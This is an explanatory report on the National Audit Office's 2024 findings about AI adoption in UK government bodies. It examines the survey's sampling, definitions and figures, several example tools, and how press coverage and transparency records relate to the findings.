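# The National Audit Office's 2024 findings on the use of AI in UK government

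## The report and how its survey was carried out

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is a report to the UK Parliament on how well central government had prepared to use AI in public services. Its main evidence on adoption is a survey of 89 departments and other public organisations in autumn 2023. Of those that replied, 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. These figures depend heavily on which organisations the NAO surveyed and what it told them to count as AI.

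The National Audit Office (NAO) scrutinises public spending for Parliament. It is independent of government and the civil service, and its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. NAO staff audit the accounts of departments and other public bodies. They also write value-for-money reports, in which they examine an area of government spending, judge whether the public got value from it and recommend improvements. The AI report is a value-for-money report that the NAO published on 15 March 2024 as House of Commons paper HC 612.

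Most AI work in government was then at an early stage, with little spending to review, so the NAO examined how effectively the government had set itself up to take the opportunities of AI in public services and limit the risks. It focused mainly on the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which shared responsibility for AI. Within the Cabinet Office, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) set the direction and standards for digital technology across government, and a new Incubator for Artificial Intelligence was to lend departments technical experts. DSIT oversaw the 2021 National AI Strategy. The two departments were drafting a strategy for AI in the public sector with the Treasury, but the draft did not specify which of them was responsible for it. The NAO considered this a risk to value for money. It recommended that the Cabinet Office write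 an implementation plan, publish measures of progress and find a way for government bodies to share what they learned.

Ministers have since rearranged these units twice. In July 2024 they moved the CDDO and the Incubator into DSIT (Horton, 2024, *Government relaunches DSIT as digital centre of government*), and in July 2026 they broke DSIT up. AI strategy and public sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office (UK government, 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*). Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which is now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (National Audit Office, 2026, *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26*).

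### Which bodies the survey covered

The NAO surveyed 89 government bodies, made up of departments and arm's-length bodies, and left others out to keep the survey practical. An arm's-length body, such as Natural England, is a public organisation that a department funds or sponsors but does not run day to day.

The sample included 17 of the 24 ministerial departments. It left out the Northern Ireland Office, the offices of the Secretaries of State for Scotland and Wales, the Office of the Advocate General for Scotland, the Attorney General's Office, and the offices of the Leaders of the Commons and the Lords. It included all 20 non-ministerial departments, among them HM Revenue & Customs and the Crown Prosecution Service. These work much as other departments do but have no minister of their own, usually because direct political oversight of their subject would be unnecessary or improper.

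The other 52 were arm's-length bodies, chosen by size. The auditors started from the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies 2020* (2021), a dataset of such organisations, and updated it with a revised list from the Cabinet Office. They took bodies that spent about £83 million or more a year on their operations. They also included smaller bodies that had more than £83 million of annually managed expenditure (the Treasury's category for spending that is hard to cap, such as welfare and pensions) or that managed large funds or grants. The auditors then dropped bodies that had closed since the dataset came out, bodies that had not operated for a full year by autumn 2023, and bodies that could not answer for reasons of national security. They did not say how many bodies were in the last group, and the results exclude any AI those bodies use.

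The £83 million threshold did not apply to departments. The sample included the Charity Commission and the National Archives, both non-ministerial departments, although together they spent only about £51 million in 2018-19, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies 2019 2020*.

| Type of government body | In existence | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial departments | 24 | 17 |
| Non-ministerial departments | 20 | 20 |
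| Arm's-length bodies (executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies) | about 275 | 52 |
| Total | about 319 | 89 |

The 2020 dataset lists 295 bodies, according to *Public bodies reform*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works. That total includes 20 non-ministerial departments, which the Cabinet Office counts as arm's-length bodies but the NAO counted separately. Excluding them gives the figure of about 275, and the 52 bodies in the sample are fewer than one in five of these.

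Yet the same 52 accounted for approximately 98% of arm's-length bodies' operational spending in the dataset, by the NAO's calculation. A few organisations do nearly all the spending. In 2018-19 the 30 largest of the 295 bodies then on the Cabinet Office's list made up 97.9% of the total. The Cabinet Office's *ALB Landscape Analysis 2023*, which covers the financial year before the survey, lists 305 bodies. Of these, 117 (38%) are committees that exist only to give advice, and they accounted for 0.005% of the spending.

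Leaving them out was sensible, since many advisory bodies have no permanent staff and questions about deploying AI would hardly apply to a local committee on the appointment of magistrates. The survey's percentages are therefore shares of the departments and large arm's-length bodies that replied. Each reply has the same weight, so the National Archives counts as much as the Department for Work and Pensions. The NAO warned that the survey is not a census and called for caution in applying its findings to smaller bodies.

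The 98% also includes a lot of money that the surveyed bodies pass on to organisations that the NAO did not survey. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies* names NHS England and the Education and Skills Funding Agency among three organisations that together account for around 80% of all spending by arm's-length bodies. NHS England spends most of its income on funding local NHS bodies, and the agency funded schools and apprenticeships. The survey did not cover AI use within the NHS, in schools or in local councils. A hospital's use of AI to read scans, for example, would not appear in the results, even though the hospital's funding may well be part of the 98%.

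The list that the auditors sampled from did not include some national organisations. Public corporations such as the BBC and Channel 4 are not arm's-length bodies under the Cabinet Office's definition. The Office for National Statistics, which classifies organisations for the national accounts, counts a much wider range of bodies. According to the National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021), the statistics office counted 830 central government bodies for March 2019, excluding departments, while the Cabinet Office counted 295.

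### Who answered, and when

Before the survey went out, the NAO showed it to three organisations with relevant expertise: the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Data Science Campus of the Office for National Statistics, and the Government Internal Audit Agency. They commented on the definitions and on the clarity and coverage of the questions. In September 2023, two government bodies tried out the questions and the online software.

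Each body sent one reply, from someone with authority to answer for the whole organisation. The NAO suggested the chief digital and information officer or an equivalent, but let each body choose. Replies arrived between the start of October and 19 December 2023, mostly in October. They are self-reported, and the NAO did not verify them.

Of the 89 bodies surveyed, 87 replied, a response rate of 98% (unrelated to the 98% of spending). The two missing replies could have changed any of the survey's percentages by about two points at most, so non-response is a minor concern compared with how the 89 bodies were selected.

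The questions covered AI in use, AI in trial or planning, governance and risk management, the barriers bodies faced, and the help they wanted from the centre of government. For AI already deployed, the auditors asked about each use case (one application of AI to one task) individually. For trials and plans, they asked about a body's use cases collectively: roughly how many there were, what purposes they served and what impacts the body was aiming for, with a short summary of up to three examples. When a body ticked "other" and wrote in its own answer, the study team moved the answer into an existing category if it fitted one, and an NAO reviewer from outside the team checked the recoding.

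### What counted as AI

For this survey, the NAO defined AI as computer systems that use some form of machine learning, which it explained as learning from data how to do a task "rather than being explicitly programmed". This includes language processing, prediction from data, and image or voice recognition. The definition therefore covers much more than chatbots, including models that sort satellite images into types of land cover and techniques that long predate the recent wave of generative AI (systems that create new text, images, video, audio or code).

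The auditors then made three exclusions, and each of them lowers the count.

The survey left out simple rules-based automation. For example, a department that pays grants might use software to pick out applications for a closer look. It would report this as AI if the software had learned from past cases which claims tend to be fraudulent, but not if the software flagged every claim above a £10,000 limit chosen by an official. The survey results are a poor guide to how much of government's work is automated, because a body could process thousands of cases a day by fixed rules and truthfully answer that it had no AI.

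The survey also excluded AI that comes by default inside an existing tool, such as email spam filters and suggested email replies. Many spam filters learn from data, so they would otherwise have met the definition. Nearly every organisation with email has one, so counting them would have pushed the share of bodies with deployed AI towards 100% and made the figure useless for distinguishing between bodies.

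The last exclusion was individual employees' own ad hoc use of publicly available AI, so the survey captures only what organisations had decided to adopt. An official who used a public chatbot to summarise meeting notes in October 2023 added nothing to the count, however many colleagues did the same. If the department itself had been testing an assistant for that purpose, it would have had a pilot to report. The examples that bodies gave of AI in trial or planning included several tools of this kind, such as virtual assistants that help staff produce emails, documents and presentations.

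### Interviews, case studies and documents

The survey was the largest part of the fieldwork, which ran from September 2023 to February 2024. The NAO also held 14 interviews at the centre of government, with people from the CDDO, DSIT and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, on subjects including strategy, ethics, data quality and skills. It held eight more with other government bodies. The Department for Transport, the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities and the energy regulator Ofgem described their own experience of adopting AI. Others spoke about their specialisms, such as the Crown Commercial Service on buying AI and the Information Commissioner's Office on data protection. The NAO held five further interviews with technology stakeholders outside these bodies about barriers to adoption and ways to overcome them.

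The auditors held another 15 interviews for four case studies, which covered the Department for Work and Pensions, the Ministry of Justice, Natural England and the NHS AI Lab, a programme set up in 2019 to speed up the adoption of AI in health and social care. They also read published and unpublished documents from the Cabinet Office and DSIT, and papers on governance and work programmes from the case study bodies.

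The auditors used this material to check and supplement the survey. For example, only 21% of the bodies that replied had an AI strategy, and the interviews were consistent with this: the Department for Work and Pensions had set up a steering board for AI in the summer of 2023 and was still developing its strategy. The case studies are a limited check on the adoption figures, though. The auditors picked three of the four because they already had experience of deploying or piloting AI, and the NHS AI Lab for its view of adoption across the health service, which the survey did not cover. The case studies therefore could not show whether a body that reported no AI had overlooked some. The NAO described them as illustrative and "relatively light-touch", and it did not audit an individual AI use case at any of the four, so its evidence on whether the systems worked as intended comes from the people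 running them.

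## How many government bodies had deployed, piloted or planned AI

In autumn 2023, 32 of the 87 government bodies that replied to the National Audit Office's survey had fully deployed at least one AI use case. Another 32 were piloting or planning AI but had none in use, and the remaining 23 had no AI in use, being piloted or planned. These numbers come from a single question, "How would you describe your organisation's deployment of AI?", to which each body chose one of five answers.

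| Level | What the body reported | Bodies | Share of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | At least one use case fully deployed | 32 | 37% |
| Piloting | None deployed, but at least one trial in progress or complete | 22 | 25% |
| Planning | None deployed or in trial, but planning started for at least one | 10 | 11% |
| Exploring | No plans for any use case yet, but looking at opportunities | 20 | 23% |
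| None | No plans for any use case yet | 3 | 3% |

The National Audit Office published percentages for all five levels, but gave counts only for bodies that had deployed AI (32), those piloting or planning it (32) and those in the bottom two levels combined (23). The other counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit the percentages. The percentages add up to 99% because of rounding.

Each body's level depended on how far its most advanced use case had got, so it is a poor guide to how much AI the body used. A body with one tool in use would be on the top level, while a body with ten trials and nothing in use would be on the level below. The piloting level also includes completed trials, so a body that had tried a tool and dropped it could still count as piloting.

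### Why 37% and 70% cannot be added

The NAO found that 32 of the 87 bodies (37%) had deployed AI. Another 32 (37%) had not deployed any but were piloting or planning it. In total, 64 bodies (74%) had deployed AI or were piloting or planning it.

The 70% figure covers all bodies with AI trials or plans, including most of the 37% that had already deployed AI. Each body gave only one answer to the five-level question, so a body with one deployed use case and six trials counted only as deployed. The NAO also asked about trials and plans separately, and 29 of the 32 bodies with deployed AI reported some. Adding these to the 32 bodies that had only trials or plans gives 61 of 87, or 70%.

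| | Piloted or planned AI | No piloted or planned AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed AI | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| No deployed AI | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Total | 61 | 26 | 87 |

The 37% of bodies that had deployed AI overlap with the 70% that were piloting or planning it, but the 70% are easily misread as bodies that had yet to deploy any. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Committee of Public Accounts, the House of Commons committee that takes evidence on NAO reports, comes close to this misreading. It states that just over a third of bodies had deployed AI and, "in contrast", over two-thirds were piloting or planning it. Yet nearly half of the bodies in the larger group had already deployed AI. Bodies that had deployed AI were also much more likely to be piloting or planning further uses (29 of 32, or 91%) than bodies that had not were to be piloting or planning their first (32 of 55, or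 58%).

The 70% figure also doesn't show how many bodies had reached a trial. Of the 32 with nothing deployed, 22 had reached a trial and ten were only planning. The NAO did not give this split for the other 29, which had already deployed AI, so the number of bodies with a use case in trial could be between 22 and 51.

### How many use cases there were

The 32 bodies with deployed AI reported 74 use cases. The NAO found that a body typically had one or two, but the mean was 2.3, so at least one body must have had three or more. The total depends on what each body counted as one use case, and 15 of the 32 had no register of their live AI to count from.

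The 61 bodies gave approximate counts of the AI use cases they were trialling or planning, with a median of four. The NAO gave no total, but a median of four means that at least 31 bodies reported four or more. If the other 30 had at least one each, there were at least 154 use cases in trial or planning, about twice as many as were in use. The total could be much higher, because the median does not depend on how many use cases the bodies with the most had.

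According to the NAO's analysis, 35 to 45 bodies were piloting or planning generative AI. That is 40% to 52% of those that replied, and more than half of the 61 that were piloting or planning any kind of AI. The NAO did not explain the range. It probably gave one because it relied partly on bodies' short descriptions of their trials and plans, which may have left the type of AI unclear.

### What bodies expected to deploy within a year

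Of the 61 bodies that had piloted or planned AI, 50 (82%) expected to deploy the first of these use cases within 12 months, or by about the end of 2024. Since 29 of the 61 already had AI in use, at least 21 of the 50 would be deploying it for the first time.

If every expected deployment had happened and no body had stopped using the AI it already had, the number of bodies with deployed AI would have risen in about a year from 32 (37% of those that replied) to between 53 and 64 (61% to 74%).

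This is best treated as an upper estimate, because bodies were predicting the progress of their own projects, and the person replying may often have been in charge of them. Bodies also run trials partly to find out which projects to abandon. At the Public Accounts Committee's January 2025 hearing on the NAO's report, the MP Luke Charters asked about A-cubed, a scrapped Department for Work and Pensions pilot that was meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Sarah Munby, then the senior official at DSIT, defended stopping pilots in general, saying "If all of our pilots were scaled, they were not pilots", but she did not know the details of this case.

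### Whether AI activity was increasing

The National Audit Office's press release made a stronger claim than its report. It said the survey "suggests that government is increasing its AI activity" and then gave the 70% figure. The report found that AI was not widely used but that bodies were exploring opportunities, and it described the survey as a snapshot.

The NAO could not tell whether AI activity was increasing because it had no comparable figures for an earlier year. The government reviewed its use of AI in 2019 and identified seven projects that might improve public services, but the NAO's account of that review includes no count of bodies to compare with the 37%.

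The press release's inference rests on there being much more AI in trial and planning than in use, and on most bodies expecting some of it to be in use soon. This is reasonable evidence of what bodies intended, but it is compatible with no growth in the use of AI. Suppose that government bodies always have about 150 ideas in trial or planning, and that each year they put ten into use and retire ten older tools. A survey each autumn would find far more ideas than working tools, even though the amount of AI in use stayed the same.

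The generative AI figures are better evidence of recent growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than a year before the survey, and few organisations had planned to use such tools before then. Most of the 35 to 45 bodies piloting or planning generative AI had probably started in the previous year. The press release's claim that activity was increasing was therefore probably correct. However, this argument depends on ChatGPT's release date, which is not a survey result, and it applies only to pilots and plans, not to AI in use.

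### How press reports changed the figures

Some of the exaggeration began with the NAO. Its report describes 70% as "over two-thirds", while its press release uses "nearly three quarters", which is less accurate. The University of Exeter, where study team member Alan Brown is a professor, published its own release, *Government’s approach to realising benefits of AI assessed in new report*. It says government is "rapidly increasing" its AI activity, but the survey does not support "rapidly" because it did not measure a rate of change. The line under the headline also describes a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults, apparently left over from a release about another study.

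News reports often misstated which bodies the figures covered. Articles in the Independent (McKeon, 2024) and on LBC (2024), both titled *Whitehall lacks the skills to implement AI, says National Audit Office*, reported that "70% of Whitehall departments were exploring opportunities" to use AI. The 70% cannot refer to departments alone, because it represents 61 bodies and the sample included only 37 departments. "Exploring" is also too weak, because in the survey it described bodies with no plans yet, and all 61 had at least begun planning. The NAO invited this confusion by using "exploring" loosely in its summary to cover trials and plans as well.

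Horton's *AI not widely used in government* (2024) gave the percentages correctly but applied the main finding to "the public sector", most of which the survey did not cover. Smaller errors concerned the number of bodies surveyed. Computer Weekly's *Government needs ‘realistic plan’ for adopting AI, says NAO* gave this as 80, and the technology news site Tech Monitor gave it as 87, which is only the number that replied.

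The error that most changed a finding came from UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, which reported that 21% of bodies had an AI strategy and 16% were working on one. The NAO's figure for bodies with plans to develop one is 61%, so UKAuthority probably swapped the digits. This reduces the share of bodies that had or planned a strategy from 82% to 37%. Such plans were just as common among the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, of which only seven had a strategy and 21 more planned one. UKAuthority also wrote that 37% of bodies "had plans" to deploy AI, although 22 of the 32 bodies in that group had already reached a trial.

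At the January 2025 hearing, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, cited only the 70% figure when he introduced the NAO's findings. He quoted it accurately but did not mention that just 37% of bodies had any AI in use, or that the figures were by then more than a year old.

### What held bodies back

The NAO also asked each body which of 13 possible barriers applied. The most common were difficulty recruiting or retaining staff with AI skills and lack of funding (70% each), followed by uncertainty about legal liability (67%) and a lack of good or available data (62%). Only 15% reported a lack of demand from senior leaders. These percentages measure how common each barrier was, not how serious, so Local Government Lawyer's *Legal risks are keeping Government bodies from embracing AI, survey shows* was wrong to call legal risk the "third most pressing concern".

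## What the AI was used for

Government bodies used AI mostly for internal work. Of the 32 bodies with AI in use, 21 used it to help officials make decisions, and only six had a tool that interacted directly with the public. The National Audit Office gave bodies four purposes to choose from and a space to add any other.

| Purpose | Bodies with deployed AI (of 32) | Bodies with piloted or planned AI (of 61) |
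|---|---|---|
| Supporting operational decisions | 21 (66%) | 46 (75%) |
| Research or monitoring | 19 (59%) | 32 (52%) |
| Improving internal processes | 19 (59%) | 53 (87%) |
| Serving or dealing with the public directly | 6 (19%) | 18 (30%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 0 |

Operational decisions include who is eligible for a service, which cases to handle first and when to take enforcement action. The survey's example was a model that predicts which users are likely to fare badly, so that staff can direct help to them. For research or monitoring, the examples were estimating traffic from satellite images and predicting the energy efficiency of buildings. Tools that help staff find or combine information counted as improving internal processes. The example of a direct public service was a chatbot that writes a personal reply to each query.

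The table shows how many bodies used AI for each purpose, so it does not show how the 74 deployed use cases divide between purposes. A body could choose several purposes, but each counted only once per body. A department with six fraud models and one chatbot would add one to the first row and one to the fourth. Six bodies had AI that dealt with the public, so the number of such use cases could in principle be anywhere from six to 48. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because bodies typically had only one or two use cases of any kind.

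The summary of the NAO's report lists decision-making and internal processes as the most common purposes of deployed AI, but research or monitoring was just as common as internal processes. The two purposes it lists were the most common for AI in trial or planning, with internal processes first and research or monitoring well behind.

The counting rule explains some of the difference between the two columns. Bodies had a median of four use cases in trial or planning, so they had more chances to report each purpose than they had for AI in use. But research or monitoring still fell from 59% to 52%, while internal processes rose by 28 percentage points. Bodies' interest had probably shifted towards office work, which would fit the arrival of generative AI that drafts and summarises text.

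### Three tools already in use

The NAO's report describes three deployed tools. All three predate ChatGPT, and none is generative. The most common purpose of the AI was to help officials decide matters such as eligibility or enforcement, but none of the three tools is a clear example of this.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, introduced its digital assistant early in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to HMRC's June 2025 public record of the tool, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) matches the user's typed question to the closest one it can recognise. The user then gets an answer staff prepared in advance, with links to official guidance. If the match is weak, the assistant offers a choice of possible meanings or prompts the user to rephrase. On some subjects the user can move to a webchat with an adviser, who sees the conversation so far.

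This design prevents the assistant from making up an answer, though it can still pick the wrong one. In a test in March 2025, it scored 83% on questions that it should have recognised. It covered 60 of more than 120 taxes. It gives only general information because users do not log in.

HMRC counted 5.48 million uses between April 2024 and early March 2025, 18.8% more than in the previous tax year. About 909,000 users went on to an adviser, a fall of 20%. HMRC sees the fall as good news because it believes fewer people needed an adviser. That may be right, but the number would also fall if more people gave up or phoned instead, and the count stopped a month before the tax year ended.

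The assistant is still running. Customs Declarations UK, an unofficial website, reports that it handled more than 6.3 million interactions in 2025-26 and that HMRC is working to make it more conversational. HMRC wants at least 90% of its dealings with customers to take place online by 2030, up from about 76%. *HMRC’s plans for AI*, from ICAS, the Scottish institute of accountants, gives the assistant as an example of how AI could help. HMRC's own list of digital improvements includes a plan to "integrate AI" into the assistant, which presumably means newer, generative AI, since the NAO's survey already counted the assistant as AI.

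In May 2026, after several years of development and trials, the government officially launched GOV.UK Chat, a separate chatbot of that newer kind. It runs on Claude, a large language model (a system that learns to write from huge amounts of text), according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). It draws on about 80,000 pages of official information and answers questions about tax and many other subjects, according to *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, by ICAEW, the institute of accountants for England and Wales. Unlike HMRC's assistant, it can answer a question for which nobody has prepared a reply, but ICAEW advises caution about its answers.

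HM Land Registry, which records land ownership in England and Wales, uses AI to compare documents. When a developer plans a new housing estate, it agrees a model transfer deed with the Land Registry, and the deed for each plot should then match the model. Caseworkers used to look for differences by eye. Kainos' *HM Land Registry* (2021), a case study by the company that developed the tool, describes how a caseworker uploads the documents, Amazon's text recognition service extracts the words, and the tool highlights differences, including in signatures, checkboxes and dates. The caseworker then decides what to do about them.

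Kainos, the supplier, claims in its marketing that the tool finds 100% of differences and halves the time needed for a check that used to take 10 to 15 minutes. No test results support either claim. The first is hard to believe because the tool relies on text recognition, and a misread word could hide a difference.

In a news story on its work in 2024-25, HM Land Registry still described the tool as automating this work, and mentioned that it had won recognition at an AI awards event in 2024. The AI section of its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) covers newer tools instead. One is an assistant, available to all staff since January 2026, that helps them find answers in the Land Registry's guidance. Another extracts information from scanned records of local land charges, such as planning conditions and tree preservation orders. Four people used it to process the London Borough of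 Newham's records in four weeks, a job the Land Registry estimates would otherwise have taken 20 people three months.

The third tool produces Living England, a map of England's habitats that Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, launched in April 2022. Natural England's *Living England*, a technical guide to an earlier edition, describes the method. Software first divides the land into patches of similar habitat. A Random Forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then assigns each patch to a habitat type. It learns from places where surveyors have recorded the habitat, then predicts the habitat in places nobody has visited. The project uses more than 80,000 field records and over 350 layers of satellite and other geographical data, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *Living England habitat map*.

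The model behind the map still depends on manual surveys, and Natural England substantially increased the amount of field data for the latest edition, which covers 2022-23. Computer Weekly's *Natural England clears clouds with machine learning* is therefore not quite right to contrast the map with "the manual surveys of the past". The article also reports that the map tracks changes in habitats, which Woodget (2024), a member of the project team, presents as an aim for future editions in the blog post *Living England*. The 2022-23 edition was the first to use a standard method that would allow a fair comparison with later maps.

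That edition sorts England into 16 habitats and gives each prediction a reliability rating, from very high to very low. Officials use the map to help decide where to focus farming schemes, and companies have built it into products for landowners, including an app that finds places to plant trees. Woodget wrote that the team aimed to release the next edition in 2026. In early December 2026, the latest edition still appeared to be Natural England's *Living England 2022-23* (2024).

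### What bodies were piloting or planning

The 61 bodies that were trialling or planning to use AI could each describe up to three examples in their own words. The NAO used these answers to illustrate eight common types of use.

| Type of AI | Examples that bodies gave |
|---|---|
| Reading documents | Copying text from forms into a case management system; comparing documents for discrepancies |
| Classifying images | Watching traffic flow and accidents on CCTV; using facial recognition to catch people who sit tests for others |
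| Coding help | Translating software from one programming language to another |
| Fraud and error detection | Picking out organisations that may be fraudulent; looking for unusual patterns in invoices |
| Virtual assistants | Drafting emails, presentations and spreadsheets on request |
| Text generation | Summarising customer reviews; rewriting court reports so that the children in a case can understand them |
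| Research and monitoring | Analysing data on carbon capture; watching markets for signs of harm to consumers |
| Managing casework | Matching cases to the most suitable member of staff; sending letters to the right team |

These examples show the range of bodies' plans, but not how common each type was. The NAO did not publish a count for each type. At least 31 of the 61 bodies had four or more use cases in trial or planning, so they could not have described them all. The best indication of frequency is the NAO's separate estimate that 35 to 45 bodies were piloting or planning generative AI, the technology behind most coding help, virtual assistants and text generation.

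The consequences of a mistake also vary widely, and the purpose categories do not separate uses by risk. An official can quickly correct a clumsy draft email, but a false match by a facial recognition system could lead to an honest candidate being accused of cheating.

The NAO argued that bodies with similar projects could share what they learned. For example, at least one body was piloting or planning to use AI to compare documents for discrepancies, something HM Land Registry's caseworkers had been doing since 2021 or earlier. Of the 87 bodies that replied to the survey, 74% rated support for sharing knowledge as very important, a higher share than for any other kind of support from the centre of government.

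### What bodies expected to gain

Most bodies hoped AI would improve their existing services. The NAO counted these answers once per body, as it did with the purposes.

| Expected result | Bodies with deployed AI (of 32) | Bodies with piloted or planned AI (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality | 28 (88%) | 56 (92%) |
| Greater efficiency | 22 (69%) | 54 (89%) |
| Faster service | 20 (63%) | 51 (84%) |
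| New services | 12 (38%) | 20 (33%) |
| More personal services | 5 (16%) | 15 (25%) |
| Substantial redesign of a service | 5 (16%) | 22 (36%) |
| Other | 5 (16%) | 2 (3%) |

All of these are expectations, even for tools already in use. Efficiency meant reducing the cost of a service, but a body could also choose it if it expected AI to free up staff for other work without reducing its spending.

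Ten of the 32 bodies using AI did not expect it to improve efficiency. But in autumn 2023 the CDDO, the Cabinet Office's digital unit, estimated that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks, with productivity gains worth billions of pounds. It based this estimate on how civil servants spend their time and the effect of automating their routine tasks. It did not examine whether this was feasible or what it would cost.

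The largest proportional difference between AI in use and AI in trial or planning is in substantial redesign, which only five bodies expected from the former but 22 wanted from the latter. The NAO suggested that bodies might see more opportunity for transformation ahead. Part of the difference may arise because there were more use cases in trial than in use, and a body was counted if just one of them aimed at substantial redesign. This cannot explain all of it, because the share of bodies hoping for new services was slightly lower for AI in trial or planning.

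The wording of the questions may matter more. The NAO asked bodies what they "expect to achieve" with deployed AI but what they were "aiming to achieve" with trials and plans, and it is easier to aim for a redesign than to expect one. Projects that would transform a service are also likely to be harder to finish than those that speed up an existing task. If so, many of the 22 bodies' more ambitious projects may never have reached deployment, and a later survey could again show few redesigns among the tools in use.

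### Who built the deployed tools

Government bodies developed 29 of the 74 deployed use cases (39%) with commercial suppliers or other partners outside the public sector. They bought another five (7%) off the shelf. The NAO did not specify who built the other 40 (54%), but public bodies probably built most of them. These percentages are shares of use cases, unlike the figures for purposes and expected results.

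The number of off-the-shelf purchases was low partly because the survey excluded AI that came by default in existing tools. The boundary between buying a product and developing one with a partner is also unclear. HM Land Registry's tool looks like a joint development, since Kainos designed it around the Land Registry's documents. HMRC's assistant is harder to classify because Microsoft provides the software and the language model as a service, but HMRC's developers built the chat window and its content designers work with Microsoft's on the answers.

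A government body may know less about how an AI tool works if it bought the tool than if its own staff built it. In 2020 the Crown Commercial Service, which arranges contracts for public bodies, launched a purchasing system for AI. It includes standard contract terms on data protection and intellectual property, and guidance on what to ask suppliers about bias and other ethical matters. The NAO described these as basic assurance measures. When the NAO published its report, the CDDO was still considering how to help public bodies check the technical quality of the AI they had bought.

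## What the survey could not show, and what other evidence adds

The survey recorded what 87 government bodies reported about their own AI in autumn 2023. The NAO did not check whether the bodies had found all their AI, how many people used it, or whether it had saved time or money. Other sources fill some of these gaps, but each measures something different.

### Whether bodies knew what AI they had

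Some bodies would have struggled to answer the survey fully. The National Audit Office asked the 32 bodies that had deployed AI how they kept track of it and managed its risks.

| What bodies with deployed AI reported | Bodies (of 32) |
|---|---|
| A named person was always or usually accountable for AI use cases | 24 |
| The organisation always or usually identified AI use cases centrally before deployment | 15 |
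| Risk and quality assurance processes explicitly covered AI | 15 |
| No register of live AI use cases | 15 |
| AI use cases always or usually complied with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 8 |

An official answering for a large department that had no register of its AI tools would have had to ask around, and could easily have missed a model that one team had built for itself. The count of 74 deployed use cases may therefore be too low. The share of bodies that had deployed AI, reported as 37%, may also be too low, because a body that overlooked its only AI tool would have reported having none.

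The NAO suggested that some bodies had no register because they typically had only one or two AI use cases each. That is plausible for a small regulator with a single tool, but the bodies counted their own use cases, so the low numbers are weak evidence that a register was unnecessary. The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the largest departments, was still setting up an inventory of its AI projects during the NAO's fieldwork.

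Bodies could also have overreported their use of AI, for example by counting simple automation as AI or describing a tool as fully deployed when only one office used it. The numbers of trials and plans were approximate, so they could be too high or too low by a wider margin than the count of AI in use.

People outside the NAO cannot recheck the results. In July 2024 someone used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for a copy of the survey and the CDDO's correspondence about how much civil service work AI could automate. The NAO refused both requests in August. In its reply, *NAO report on AI use in government* (2024), it explained that bodies had answered in confidence, on the understanding that it would publish only combined results. It argued that releasing the material would make bodies less willing to volunteer information, so auditors would have to rely more often on their legal powers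 to obtain it, which would be slower and cost more.

Confidentiality probably helped, because bodies had less reason to hide an embarrassing answer, such as having no register, and all but two of them replied. But nobody outside the NAO can see what each body counted as a use case, or check whether any left out a tool it was known to have. The exemption the NAO relied on is for public auditors, so a researcher could ask the bodies themselves for their replies. The bodies might still refuse on other grounds, and the NAO did not publish a list of the 52 arm's-length bodies in its sample.

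### What public records can check

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the government's standard for publishing records of public bodies' algorithmic tools, allows a partial check. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. In the survey, four bodies said their deployed AI always complied with the standard, four said it usually did, 11 said sometimes, one said rarely and 12 said never.

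Very few records existed at the time. The Data in Government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, of which officials had added 53 in the previous 12 months. That leaves six in May 2024, and probably no more when bodies answered the survey, so at least two of the eight bodies that claimed to comply had probably not published any.

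The eight bodies may have been right to report compliance. Some may have considered themselves compliant because they had no AI that the standard covered, and so nothing to publish. Others may have filled in the template without publishing it. The answer "never" is just as ambiguous, since a body that used AI only to classify satellite images might also have had nothing to record. The survey's compliance figure is therefore a poor guide to how many tools the public could read about.

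The standard was voluntary when bodies answered the survey. The UK government made it mandatory for all departments on 6 February 2024, and the requirement extended to arm's-length bodies in 2025, according to an April 2026 OECD article. The Committee of Public Accounts reported that there were 33 records by January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. DSIT officials agreed that there should be more and told the committee that the pace had picked up.

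Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, gave one reason for the delay in an interview with the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency. Departments had agreed to the requirement, but their teams would not necessarily send in records straight away, so officials had to plan how to work with them.

The increase from six records to 59 in a year is a poor measure of growth in AI use, because much of it came from departments documenting tools they already had. HMRC's record of its digital assistant, for instance, dates from June 2025, about five years after HMRC introduced the assistant.

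The records also cannot show how many AI tools the survey missed. The standard covers algorithms in general, so some of the recorded tools may not be AI. It leaves out many tools that only help staff with internal work, which was a common use of AI in the survey. The government lets bodies withhold information that is too sensitive to publish.

In February 2026, DSIT minister Ian Murray nevertheless pointed to the standard when an MP asked whether the department kept or planned to keep a register of AI systems across government (*Government Departments*, 2026, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records). A complete set of ATRS records would be useful, but it would not be a register of all the AI in government.

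### How many people used AI

The survey counted organisations and use cases, so it could not show how many people used AI. HMRC's assistant, with millions of uses a year, would count as one use case, the same as a model that one analyst runs twice a year.

The NAO also left out employees' own use of public chatbots, which was probably common by then. *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), by Jonathan Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 938 UK professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. Of these, 22% used a generative AI system and 45% knew of its use in their area of work. Bright had spoken to the NAO while it was designing its study.

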